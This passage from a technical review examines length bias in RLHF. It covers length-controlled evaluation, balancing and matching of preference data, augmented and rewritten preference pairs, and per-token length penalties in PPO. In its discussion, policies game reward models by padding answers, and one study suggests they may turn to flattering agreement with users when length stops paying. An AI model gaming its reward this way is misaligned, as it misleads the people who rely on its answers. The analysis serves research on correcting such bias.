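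Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, extended the comparison to the whole curve of score against length. They trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model, Vicuna, many times with different reward models and reinforcement learning settings, and took up to three versions from each run. GPT-4 compared each version's answers to 300 prompts with those of the SFT model. Their score was

$$50 + 100 \times \frac{n_{\text{win}} - n_{\text{lose}}}{n}$$

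so a score of 60 means that wins exceeded losses by a tenth of the prompts. They plotted this score against mean answer length and traced the upper edge of the points for each method. This edge is the Pareto front, made up of the versions that no other version beats on score without being longer. They used the same principle to pick models of similar average length for a small human study.

Suppose that ordinary PPO scores 61 at 260 tokens, and that adding a length penalty gives 55 at 180 tokens. The penalty may still have improved the answers for their length. To check, we can compare it with ordinary PPO at 180 tokens, reached by stopping training early or using a stronger KL penalty. If ordinary PPO scores only 51 there, the length penalty gives better answers at that length. If it also scores 55, the length penalty does no better than early stopping or a stronger KL penalty. The judge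 may still favour longer answers, but at the same length that bias should help both sides of the comparison about equally.

Producing this curve takes many training runs, and because it follows the upper edge of noisy scores, it tends to favor whichever method had the most attempts. Chen and colleagues gave the competing methods more attempts, so this effect put their own reward model at a disadvantage. The curve also doesn't show which length is best. That hardly matters for choosing a training method if one method's curve is higher at every length, but if the curves cross, the developer still has to decide how long answers should be.

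### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Most teams cannot afford many training runs or large human studies, and Dubois and colleagues built the regression approach into an automatic benchmark instead. For a model *m*, baseline *b* and instruction *x*, they predict the GPT-4 Turbo judge's preference as

$$\sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \varphi_m \tanh\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

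where *s* is the standard deviation of the length differences. The tanh function levels off, so once an answer is much longer than the baseline, still more text changes little. The last term allows for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. To get the length-controlled win rate, they drop the length term and average the predictions over all instructions. A model compared with itself still scores 50%, and swapping the two models turns a win rate of 60% into 40%, as with an ordinary win rate.

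Without the control, GPT-4 Turbo's score ranged from 22.9% when prompted to be concise to 64.3% when prompted to be detailed. With it, the range narrowed to 41.9–51.6%. The control also changed the order of the leaderboard. Snorkel's fine-tuned Mistral model dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about half as long, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. Open models trained with RLHF lost the most places.

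Very short answers can inflate the length-controlled win rate. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of a GPT-4 model's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length, compared with a raw win rate of 3.7%. Constraining φ to stay small lowered the prediction to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure. A length penalty strong enough to produce fragments could have the same effect.

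Dubois and colleagues validated the method against Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The method raised the rank correlation between the two leaderboards from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the improvement was not quite significant (p = 0.07). That suggests GPT-4 Turbo preferred length more than people did, though the Arena's voters may have been biased too. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang later added length and formatting to the regression behind the Arena's rankings. Of these features, length had by far the largest effect on human votes. With the control, GPT-4o-mini fell below most frontier models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

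The method is still in use in 2026, often inside newer benchmarks. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, cites length-controlled AlpacaEval as evidence that an apparent gap in quality can be mostly due to length. Arena-Hard-v2, another benchmark with model judges, includes a length term in its Bradley–Terry model. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) used that benchmark to compare policies trained to control length.

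*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) estimates the effect of length from each model's answers under several verbosity conditions. It then lowers the scores of answers longer than a reference length and raises those of shorter ones, while answers with a safety-critical error stay at zero. Varying verbosity deliberately gives a better estimate than relying on chance differences in length, though a model told to write more also adds content. AlpacaEval's 0.98 correlation comes from models of early 2024 and may not hold for current ones.

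### Quality that comes with length

Longer answers often win because they contain more of what the reader wants, and all of these regressions remove that advantage along with the bias when they set length equal. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own length control, noting that a worked explanation may make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better.

Hu and colleagues tested this by having human raters compare GPT-4's ordinary answers with each of three other sets: its concise answers and its detailed answers, both described earlier, and answers prompted to be detailed, relevant and logical.

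| Prompt | Human win rate | Raw win rate, model judge | Length-controlled, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The raw win rate was closer to people's choices than the length-controlled win rate in every row. The length-controlled win rate showed no effect from the third prompt, although people preferred its answers two times out of three.

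But Dubois and colleagues would count much of this as success. They wanted a score that describes the model and does not change when the model is asked to write more, so the same model should stay near 50% whatever the prompt. The human win rates in the table are also raw preferences, so they include any length bias the raters had. The two teams are measuring different things. A developer choosing which policy to release needs to know which answers serve users better, length included, while a researcher asking whether training improved anything besides length needs to compare answers at equal length.

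Graded answers give another reason to worry about regressions. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six model judges scored answers against lists of required points. Within a question, longer answers scored higher, with median rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.74. Yet one family of answer sheets, averaging about 230 characters per answer, had a mean score of 0.875, while the other, averaging about 520, had a mean score of 0.868. Longer answers to the same question scored higher because they covered more of the required points, but the wordier family gained nothing from its style. A regression fitted to the individual answers could attribute the effect of completeness to length and wrongly lower the wordier family's adjusted score.

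Judges could instead work from such a list and skip the length adjustment, but this works only if the list captures what matters. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers assessed legal work that a model had written at three intended levels of quality. Their direct comparisons recovered the intended order well (mean rank correlation 0.91), but their rubric scores barely did (0.15).

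Hu and colleagues propose comparing each answer with a baseline of similar length instead. They had GPT-4 write reference answers in five ranges, from 0–200 words up to 800–1,000, and compared each answer with the reference from its own range. The model judge then came within about one point of human raters on all three prompts. With this method, DPO still improved the open Tülu 2 models according to the GPT-4 judge, but by less. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the gain was 7.0 points instead of 8.3. However, the ranges are so wide that the method barely controls length for short answers. Both egg answers, for example, fall within the first range. The method can also give long answers to simple questions a weak baseline, since an 800-word reference on boiling an egg would be easy to beat.

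Reporting the raw and adjusted win rates together gives a rough range. The adjusted rate is the better guide if judges' preference for length is entirely bias, and the raw rate is better if that preference entirely reflects content. Lee and colleagues' summaries won by either measure. With a length penalty, the two rates can fall on opposite sides of 50%. If a policy trained to give shorter answers wins 45% of raw comparisons and 55% after adjustment, it may be better or worse than the original, and more votes of the same kind will not settle which. Li and colleagues hope to run randomised trials of length and formatting with human voters, which would at least show how much of the preference remains when the content stays the same.

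## Balancing and matching preference data by length

Developers can first address length in the preference data, before training a reward model, by either balancing the data or matching it. Balanced data may contain pairs whose answers differ greatly in length, but at each size of difference the longer answer wins as often as it loses, so length does not help predict the winner. Matched data contains only pairs whose answers are nearly the same length. The pair of 40-word and 200-word egg answers could stay in a balanced dataset if another pair with a similar length gap had the opposite result, but matching would remove it regardless of which answer won.

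### The algorithm and its cost

Singhal and colleagues balanced a dataset by sorting its pairs into bins 10 tokens wide, according to how much longer or shorter the chosen answer was than the rejected one. They then compared each bin with the bin for the opposite length difference and dropped pairs from the larger one until the counts matched. For example, they kept as many pairs in which the chosen answer was 20 tokens longer as pairs in which it was 20 tokens shorter. The next table applies this method to an invented dataset of 9,500 pairs, with wider bins to keep the table short.

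| Difference in length (tokens) | Longer answer chosen | Shorter answer chosen | Pairs kept | Pairs discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 2,100 | 1,900 | 3,800 | 200 |
| 51–100 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 101–200 | 1,200 | 600 | 1,200 | 600 |
| Over 200 | 900 | 300 | 600 | 600 |
| Total | 5,700 | 3,800 | 7,600 | 1,900 |

Balancing lowers the accuracy of the rule "pick the longer answer" from 60% to 50%, but it discards a fifth of the data, including half of the pairs with the widest gaps. In general, if the longer answer wins a share *q* of the pairs, balancing discards at least a share 2*q* − 1 of them. For the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues used, this means discarding at least 11% of WebGPT, 19% of Stack and 26% of RLCD.

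Matching the same invented dataset with a length difference limit of 50 tokens would keep 4,000 pairs and discard 5,500, or 58%. The longer answer would still win 52.5% of the remaining pairs, but it would be at most 50 tokens longer.

The two methods also act differently on the reward model. Take the stripped-down reward again, in which α is the weight on length, and ignore differences in content. In a matched pair the lengths are nearly equal, so the pair barely moves α in either direction. Balanced pairs with a length difference of *d* move it on average in proportion to

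$$\frac{d}{2}\big[\sigma(-\alpha d) - \sigma(\alpha d)\big]$$

Balanced data pushes the weight on length, α, back to zero whether it is positive or negative. Matched data leaves α at its starting value. A reward model trained only on matched pairs must later score sampled answers that differ by hundreds of tokens, even though it was never trained on such differences.

*ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu et al., 2024) calls the same procedure Bucket-Based Length Balancing and notes that narrower bins remove more of the bias. For example, the bottom row of the table has 300 pairs in each direction after balancing. If the length gap averages 350 tokens where the longer answer won and 250 where the shorter one did, the pairs still push α up despite the equal counts. Narrow bins avoid this but discard more data, since a bin with three pairs in one direction and one in the other loses half of them.

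A softer version reduces the skew without removing it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, divided the pairs only by whether the longer answer won, then sampled from the two groups in proportions set by a temperature. At a temperature of 1, a 60/40 split becomes 55/45. They combined this with a length penalty in the reward model's loss and used the resulting models to select data for DPO, so their results don't show what the balancing contributed.

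### Results on three datasets

In the most direct test of balancing, Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on the original and the balanced pairs, then used them for PPO with the setup described earlier. The win rates come from their panel of model judges, with no human comparisons of the policies.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model accuracy, original pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
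| Reward model accuracy, balanced pairs | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Within-prompt correlation of reward and length, original | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Within-prompt correlation of reward and length, balanced | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Mean answer length, SFT model (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean answer length, standard PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Mean answer length, PPO with balanced data | none given | 148 | 82 |
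| Simulated win rate of balanced over standard PPO | none given | 57% | 44% |

Stack is the clear success. The correlation between reward and length nearly disappeared, the policy's answers were shorter than even the SFT model's, and the judges preferred them to standard PPO's answers 57% of the time. This preference is hard to attribute to length bias, because the policy's answers were 109 tokens shorter than standard PPO's, and the same judges had preferred the longest of eight SFT answers on Stack to an ordinary one, also 57% of the time. However, standard PPO's answers typically hit the 256-token limit and were cut off, so the judges may have preferred the shorter answers because they were complete.

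The better policy on Stack came from a reward model that was eight points less accurate on held-out pairs. Some of that loss is probably an artefact of the test. If longer answers win more often in the held-out pairs, as they do in the dataset as a whole, a reward model that stops using length loses the points it gained by favouring them. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, make this argument about a set of Anthropic's assistant dialogues, where the chosen answer is the longer one in 58% of test pairs. They report accuracy separately for the pairs that the longer answer won and the pairs that it lost. A biased model that was right on 90% of the first kind and 30% of the second would score about 65% overall. A model that was right on 63% of each kind would score 63%, though it would clearly judge content better.

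The WebGPT result is still poor. A reward model that was right 60% of the time, whichever answer was longer, would score 60% on any mix of pairs. The balanced model scored 52.6%, barely above chance. With length no longer predicting the labels, it learned very little from some 16,000 pairs. Singhal and colleagues give no PPO result for this model, but a policy would have had little to learn from its reward.

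### Why length bias can survive balancing

On RLCD, balancing barely changed the correlation between reward and length. PPO with the balanced data still lengthened the answers, to 82 tokens instead of standard PPO's 94, and the judges preferred standard PPO. It is puzzling that the reward still rises with length if the longer answer wins exactly half of the pairs in each bin.

One likely reason is that balancing equalises the number of pairs favouring longer and shorter answers, but not how easy those pairs are to learn from. Singhal and colleagues found that when a reward model was confident, it usually favoured the longer answer, whether its ranking was right or wrong. They measured confidence on training pairs as the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. As confidence increased, the share of pairs in which the longer answer was chosen rose almost in proportion.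 Since most pairs stayed near zero confidence, a small set of easy pairs may determine much of what the reward model learns.

Suppose a balanced dataset has 300 pairs in which the longer answer won and 300 in which the shorter one did. In the first group, many of the losing answers are one-line brush-offs, which a neural network quickly learns to recognise. In the second group, the losing answers are long and bad for varied reasons, such as a wrong date or a rambling middle paragraph, so no simple feature identifies them. The reward model therefore learns mainly to give low scores to brush-offs, and its scores on new answers will rise with length even though the training data was balanced.

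RLCD may well be like this, because a language model told to be unhelpful wrote many of its rejected answers. The 10-token bins may also have been too wide for RLCD, where the average answer has only 45 tokens. Each bin spans more than a fifth of a typical RLCD answer, compared with about 6% on WebGPT and 4% on Stack. Singhal and colleagues tested neither explanation, and their confidence analysis covered only the original, unbalanced pairs.

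One experiment removed the easy pairs by training new reward models only on the roughly half of the data where the first model had low confidence. The correlation between reward and length fell to 0.31 on Stack but only to 0.67 on WebGPT and 0.57 on RLCD, and accuracy dropped on all three. In simulated comparisons with standard PPO, the resulting policies won 44% of the time on WebGPT and Stack and 50% on RLCD. Without its easy pairs, RLCD started to look like WebGPT, with almost every pair near zero confidence. The reward model had apparently learned something useful from the easy pairs as well as a preference for length.

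### Balancing in ChatGLM

Zhipu AI used length balancing in a working product, the Chinese chat assistant ChatGLM. Hou and colleagues collected 221,866 comparisons from human annotators, who chose between two answers to a prompt based on helpfulness and safety. The team expected people to favour longer, well-structured answers, so it balanced the pairs by length in buckets before training the reward model. It then ran PPO on models with 6 billion and 32 billion parameters.

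The larger model's answers still grew about 24%, from an average of 305.6 tokens to 379.6. Two human annotators compared the PPO and SFT models' answers to each of 400 Chinese instructions. They preferred PPO's answer 30% of the time and the SFT model's 15% of the time, and called the other 55% ties. The gain was largest in creative writing, where PPO won 40% of comparisons and lost 8%, and nearly absent in mathematics, where it won 16% and lost 14%.

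It is hard to know how much the extra length contributed. Hou and colleagues suspect that it explains part of a similar gain in creative writing when GPT-4 did the scoring. They expected people to be less biased as long as the rules were clear, and did not adjust the human votes for length. The smaller model, which people did not judge, gives slightly better evidence that PPO improved something besides length. Its answers shrank from 255.3 tokens to 237.4, but GPT-4's average score for them rose from 4.58 to 4.90 out of 10.

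These results don't isolate the effect of balancing, because Hou and colleagues report no run without it. With unbalanced data, the larger model's answers might have grown by the same 74 tokens or by far more. They also say that biases remained in the reward model despite their efforts to remove them.

They also used a reward model to pick the pairs for DPO, and the smaller model's answers rose to 427.5 tokens, two thirds longer than before training. PPO had shortened the same model's answers. Evidently, the algorithm or the sampled answers in the DPO pairs can affect answer length more than balancing the reward model's training data does.

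### Length matching in Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a more recent example of matching. The developers trained the chat version with DPO on preference pairs and then with reinforcement learning. Human labellers did little of the work of creating the pairs. In one set, a large model wrote the chosen answer and a much smaller one wrote the rejected answer. In another, GPT-4.1 picked the best and worst of several answers. Both methods favour longer answers, because larger models write more and model judges tend to rate longer answers higher.

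The team discarded chat and multi-turn pairs whose answers differed by more than 100 tokens. It did not apply the limit to the other subsets because longer answers had proved useful for reasoning tasks. The limit is loose. It would allow a 40-word egg answer to be paired with a 110-word one, and the longer answer could still win every such pair. It mainly removes pairs with extreme length differences, which most strongly encourage longer answers.

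After DPO, models trained on the filtered pairs wrote shorter answers and scored lower on benchmarks than models trained without the filter. After reinforcement learning, however, they performed better than the unfiltered models, and the reinforcement learning itself was more reliable. A team that looked only at the DPO results would probably have dropped the filter.

There is little evidence about helpfulness. The developers tried several limits and chose between the resulting models using benchmark scores, answer length and "vibe tests", their term for informally looking at sample answers. They did not run a controlled comparison with human raters. Because DPO trains the policy directly on the pairs, Olmo 3 also shows little about how a reward model trained on matched pairs would score answers of very different lengths.

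### Pairs in which the longer answer deserved to win

Neither method accounts for why the longer answer won. If labellers preferred 200-word answers about eggs because they included tables of cooking times, discarding enough of those pairs trains the reward model to give such tables no credit on average.

Bu and colleagues measured a drawback of this kind in 2025, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). Balancing weakened the link between reward and length, but overall accuracy fell, and the reward model failed more than twice as often on prompts where annotators had favoured the longer answer. Some increase in those failures is unavoidable. In the invented example above, the biased model fails on 10% of the pairs that the longer answer won, and the fairer model on 37%, although the fairer one is the better judge. Balancing is worthwhile if accuracy on the other pairs rises enough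 to make up for the new failures. Even then, those failures harm users who want long answers, such as a full tutorial on knitting a sock.

*Reward Bias Substitution* mainly argues that reward models rely on several surface features at once, each of which carries some information about quality, so suppressing one shifts training pressure onto the others. For example, a policy that can no longer raise its reward by writing more may do so by agreeing with the user, since human preference data has also shown a preference for agreement.

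Choosing answers by length can also interfere with training for factuality. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) aims to make long answers more factual. When the researchers replaced some of the rejected answers in their training pairs with others chosen for their length, factual precision fell and the number of claims per answer rose. High precision is easier to maintain in short answers, so part of the fall may only reflect fuller answers.

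Balancing can also leave a reward model biased against length. The balanced reward models for WebGPT and Stack had slightly negative correlations with length, and on Stack a correlation of −0.09 was enough for PPO to make answers a quarter shorter than the SFT model's. The judges approved of the shorter answers, but Fein and colleagues found that several recent reward models erred in the same direction and were worse at recognising correct solutions when these were long.

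### Adding pairs from other prompts

A developer can also weaken the link between length and preference by adding pairs, which avoids discarding human judgments. Singhal and colleagues tried a simple form called random pairing. They paired the rejected answer to one prompt with the preferred answer to an unrelated prompt, then labeled the first as chosen and the second as rejected. In the boiled egg example, the worse answer about eggs would be chosen over a good answer about knitting.

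This method targets length indirectly, although the researchers did not design it to. Preferred answers are longer on average than rejected ones, so in the added pairs the longer answer usually loses. Adding 25% more data in this way lowered the correlation between reward and length to 0.35 on WebGPT, 0.37 on Stack and 0.43 on RLCD. Of the changes the researchers made to reward model training, only this one did not reduce accuracy.

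Balancing had less consistent effects on the policies. On WebGPT, it cut the average length of PPO's answers from 230 tokens to 139, and the model judges rated them about equal to standard PPO's, with a win rate of 49%. On Stack, the answers stayed at the token limit and won 58% of comparisons, so the reward model had improved in some way unrelated to length. On RLCD, the answers grew to 112 tokens, longer than with standard PPO, and won only 44%. Random pairing had reduced the reward model's correlation with length on RLCD much more than balancing did, yet its policy wrote longer answers than the balanced one. A reward model's correlation with length is therefore a poor predictor of how long the policy's answers will be.

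In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) developed the idea into a general method at Google DeepMind. They assume that a preference can depend both on how well an answer serves its prompt and on artifacts, their term for properties of the answers unrelated to the prompt, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase. Ordinary preference pairs cannot always separate the two, because both answers are on topic. If 80% of the winning answers are longer, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy without using the prompt.

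Their remedy is to bring in the chosen and rejected answers from two other prompts, say one about socks and one about changing a tyre. Together with the two egg answers, that makes six answers and fifteen possible pairs for the egg prompt:

- the original pair, with its original label;
- eight pairs of one egg answer and one answer from elsewhere, in which the egg answer wins;
- six pairs of answers from elsewhere, which count as ties.

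In the eight mixed pairs, the winner is no more likely to be long than the loser. If the longer answer won 60% of the original pairs, it wins about 51% of the original and mixed pairs together. From the ties, the reward model learns that a 600-word guide to socks answers a question about eggs no better than a 60-word one. Most of the added pairs are too easy to be worth training on, so Liu and colleagues took a random half of them and kept only those on which an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This expanded their dataset from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. In the expanded dataset, the chosen answers were on average slightly shorter than the rejected ones.

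They then used the ordinary and the augmented reward models to pick the best of 64 answers sampled from Google's Gemma-2 model and to select pairs for training the same model with DPO. A GPT-4 judge compared the resulting answers with those of a GPT-4 baseline on AlpacaEval.

| Method | Reward model | Mean length (characters) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 64 | Ordinary | 2,992 | 57.6% | 40.5% |
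| Best of 64 | Augmented | 1,770 | 63.0% | 62.8% |
| DPO | Ordinary | 2,416 | 41.1% | 33.5% |
| DPO | Augmented | 1,723 | 43.3% | 52.5% |

These are among the strongest results for any change to the preference data. Answers became 29% shorter with DPO and 41% shorter with best-of-64, and both kinds of win rate rose. So, at least for this judge, the answers improved regardless of how much of its preference for length counts as bias. The ties contributed little, since DPO without them produced answers of almost the same length and a length-controlled win rate of 51.7%.

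On the reward model benchmark RewardBench, the method raised accuracy on difficult chat comparisons from 51.5% to 65.6% but lowered accuracy on reasoning from 94.6% to 90.6%. The labelling rules can also produce bad labels when a property, such as safety, matters for every prompt. An unsafe answer that labellers had rejected can become the chosen answer in a mixed pair, and a safe and an unsafe answer from other prompts are labelled a tie. Liu and colleagues suggest filtering out such pairs with a separate safety model.

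Cross-prompt pairs also address padding only indirectly. A policy asked about eggs is much more likely to pad its answer than to give advice about socks, but none of the added pairs compares a padded answer about eggs with a concise one.

### Rewriting answers to change their length

Counterfactual pairs supply that missing comparison. A language model rewrites an existing answer so that only one property changes, and the reward model trains on the result. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) applies this to length and four other biases. The researchers rewrote rejected answers to show the bias, such as by making them wordier, and kept them as rejected. Training on these pairs, mixed with human votes from Chatbot Arena, brought reward models closer to human preferences. The researchers tested the reward models, so their results don't establish how a policy's answers would change.

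Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) trained policies in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*. They started from 50,000 pairs in which the longer answer was preferred and had GPT-4o-mini produce two kinds of rewrite. One kept the meaning and changed the length, for example by adding or deleting filler. The other kept the length and changed the content, for example by removing details or substituting wrong information.

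Kim and colleagues used the first kind to find biased judgments. If a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B, but ranks B higher once A has been cut to B's length without losing any content, the original preference probably came from length. They flagged a pair as biased if more than half of such rewrites reversed the ranking. Their reference reward model failed this test on 47% of the pairs, but the longer answer had won in all of these pairs, so the share in ordinary data would be different.

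For the flagged pairs, they added the shortened A and the original B to the training data, with B as the chosen answer. They also added pairs in which an original answer was chosen over a degraded version of the same length. In effect, this matches lengths by rewriting answers, which avoids discarding every pair that doesn't already match. The final set had about 412,000 pairs.

A reward model was then fine-tuned on the data and used with PPO to train a small policy based on OpenLLaMA-3B. A model judge compared each policy with Llama-2-7B-chat on AlpacaEval, which measures length in characters.

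| Policy | Mean length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 2,061 | 25.7% | 17.0% |
| PPO, original reward model | 2,048 | 28.5% | 19.0% |
| PPO, reward model fine-tuned on rewritten pairs | 1,118 | 32.6% | 37.2% |

As with cross-prompt augmentation, the answers became shorter and both win rates rose. Another reward model, fine-tuned on the same pairs from a different starting point, gave a similar result, with answers of 1,072 characters and a length-controlled win rate of 36.1%.

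The labels may be unreliable, however. When a shortened A loses to B, the reward model's own ranking replaces the original preference. This is justified only if the shortened version kept everything of value, and a table of egg times can't fit into 40 words. Kim and colleagues used a classifier to check whether the rewrites kept their meaning, and more than 99% passed. Either GPT-4o-mini almost never lost content, even when cutting an answer to the length of a much shorter one, or the classifier was lenient.

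The reward models were also weak. On Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had preferred a clearly shorter answer, the fine-tuned model chose that answer 49% of the time, up from 25%. It no longer had a strong bias toward length, but its accuracy on these pairs was no better than chance, and it averaged 50.6% on RewardBench, where guessing gives 50%. A reward model based on ODIN's method scored almost the same on both tests, and the policy trained with it wrote answers of similar length but won only 11% of raw comparisons. So neither shortness nor measured accuracy explains why the policy trained with rewritten pairs did so much better, and the study does not identify the cause of its largest gain.

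## Length penalties in the PPO reward

Changing the preference data means training a new reward model. A length penalty avoids that. The developer keeps the reward model and subtracts from each score an amount *c* that grows with the answer's length before PPO uses the score:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - c(\ell(y))$$

This takes one line of code and no new labels. The hard part is choosing the shape of *c* and its size.

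### Forms of the penalty

The simplest choice is a constant penalty α per token, so that *c* = αℓ(*y*), as in *ODIN*. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) writes the penalty as αℓ/L_max, where L_max is the maximum answer length. There α is the total penalty for an answer of that length, and the researchers keep it small so that it does not outweigh the reward for a correct answer.

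Reward models have no common unit, so 0.001 points per token may be a heavy charge with one reward model and a trivial one with another. Singhal and colleagues therefore tied the cost to the spread of the scores:

$$R' = R + \left(1 - \frac{\ell(y)}{N}\right)\sigma$$

Here σ is a moving average of the standard deviation of rewards in a batch, and *N* is a reference length. The paper describes *N* as a length PPO should not exceed, but sets it near the SFT model's average length, at 100 tokens for WebGPT, 200 for Stack and 50 for RLCD. Answers shorter than *N* get a bonus and longer ones get a deduction, but each additional token lowers the reward by σ/*N* on either side of *N*. While σ holds steady, this is equivalent to a constant penalty per token plus a fixed bonus for every answer.

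A third form of length penalty applies only past a threshold. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026), which trains models on multi-turn tasks, does not penalize the first 2,000 tokens of a turn. The penalty then grows to about 0.1 points near 5,000 tokens and to at most 0.2 beyond that. It applies only to successful attempts.

The next table applies each form to a 100-token and a 200-token answer, with invented settings.

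| Penalty | Deducted at 100 tokens | Deducted at 200 tokens | Price of the extra 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant cost, α = 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Scaled cost, σ = 0.5 and *N* = 100 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.005 per token beyond 150 tokens | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Only the last column affects which of the two answers the policy learns to give. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a longer answer penalized by 0.10 more than the shorter one earns the same reward after the penalty if the reward model predicts that labellers would choose it 52.5% of the time. If the difference is 0.50, the predicted rate must be 62%.

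A threshold penalty set at 150 tokens stops rewarding shorter answers once they fall below that length. Under a constant or scaled penalty, a policy that has come down to 100 tokens still gains reward by going to 50, and the pressure continues down to answers as short as "Eleven minutes".

### How a per-token cost changes the odds

PPO maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the SFT model. The policy that does this perfectly has a known form, which *Reward Bias Substitution* and much other work take as a starting point:

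$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi^{SFT}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each answer keeps its probability under the SFT model, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Now replace *r* with *r* − αℓ and compare a long answer *y*₂ with a short answer *y*₁ to the same prompt. The normalising constant cancels, which leaves

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi^{SFT}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y_1 \mid x)} \cdot e^{(r_2 - r_1)/\beta} \cdot e^{-\alpha(\ell_2 - \ell_1)/\beta}$$

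The penalty's whole effect is in the last factor, which multiplies the odds of the longer answer by *e*^(−α/β) for every extra token. With α = 0.001 and β = 0.05, that is about 0.98 per token, so 35 extra tokens roughly halve the odds. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes R-DPO, a variant of DPO that builds the same factor into training without a separate reward model.

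Suppose the SFT model gives only two answers to the egg question: a 100-token answer 90% of the time and a 200-token answer 10% of the time. The reward model scores the longer one 0.2 points higher, which corresponds to labellers choosing it 55% of the time. With β at 0.05, the optimal policy behaves as follows:

| Cost per token (α) | Net lead of the longer answer | Share of long answers |
|---|---|---|
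| 0 | 0.2 | 86% |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 45% |
| 0.002 | 0 | 10% |
| 0.003 | −0.1 | 1.5% |

Without a penalty, a 55–45 preference for long answers turns a model that usually writes short answers into one that usually writes long ones. The penalty can undo this, but the useful range of α is narrow. As α rises from 0.001 to 0.003, long answers fall from nearly half of the output to almost none. The penalty's strength depends on the ratio of α to the KL coefficient β, so changing β also changes the strength of the penalty.

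Real training runs stop well short of this optimum. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports an experiment that subtracted 8 points per 100 tokens, with β at 0.02. At those settings, the formula makes a 200-token answer essentially impossible if a 100-token one is available. After 600 steps of GRPO, answers averaged 170 tokens, compared with 204 in runs without the penalty, with some loss of factual accuracy. GRPO also rescales the rewards within each group of answers, so the formula fits it only loosely. The formula is a better guide to how reward trades off against length than to how many tokens a given α will remove.

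### The coefficient that cancels the correlation

One apparently principled way to set α is to choose the value at which reward and length are no longer correlated. The covariance of *r* − αℓ with ℓ is Cov(*r*, ℓ) − α Var(ℓ), which is zero when

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,\ell)}{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)} = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_r}{\sigma_\ell}$$

This is the slope of an ordinary regression of reward on length. Here ρ is the correlation, and σ_r and σ_ℓ are the standard deviations of reward and length. With the correlation of 0.72 from WebGPT and invented standard deviations of 0.5 for reward and 50 tokens for length, the penalty that cancels the correlation is 0.0072 per token. The scaled penalty, with *N* at 100, would subtract 0.005 per token and leave some of the correlation in place. The two agree only if *N* equals σ_ℓ/ρ, which is 69 tokens here. *ODIN* makes this criticism in general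 terms, arguing that the spread of the rewards alone can't determine the coefficient because the covariance matters too.

The covariance also changes as the policy learns. For example, if a reward rises by 0.01 points per token up to 150 tokens and is flat afterwards, the regression slope is 0.01 while the policy produces answers of 50 to 150 tokens. Once its answers run from 150 to 250 tokens, the slope is zero, and a penalty that still subtracts 0.01 per token makes the reward fall with length. *Reward Bias Substitution* formalizes the general point that the slope depends on both the reward model and the distribution of answers, which changes during training.

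Re-estimating the slope on every batch gives mostly noise once the policy settles on one length, because the estimate divides by the variance in length, and almost none is left. *ODIN* keeps α constant and tunes it by trial and error.

The choice of answers for the regression also matters, because a slope fitted across all prompts has the same problem as the pooled correlations discussed earlier. In 2025, Huang and colleagues proposed a more flexible version of the length penalty, which fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. *Reward Bias Substitution* retested this method on five reward models. Across prompts from AlpacaEval, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, it rose from 0.103 to 0.116, and the sign flipped from positive to negative for three of the four recent reward models. Best-of-*n* selects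 among answers to the same prompt, so only the within-prompt correlation affects its selection, and for those three models the corrected reward favoured shorter answers.

Even a slope estimated within prompts treats all of the association as bias, so α* also takes away credit for useful content.

### PPO with a length penalty on three datasets

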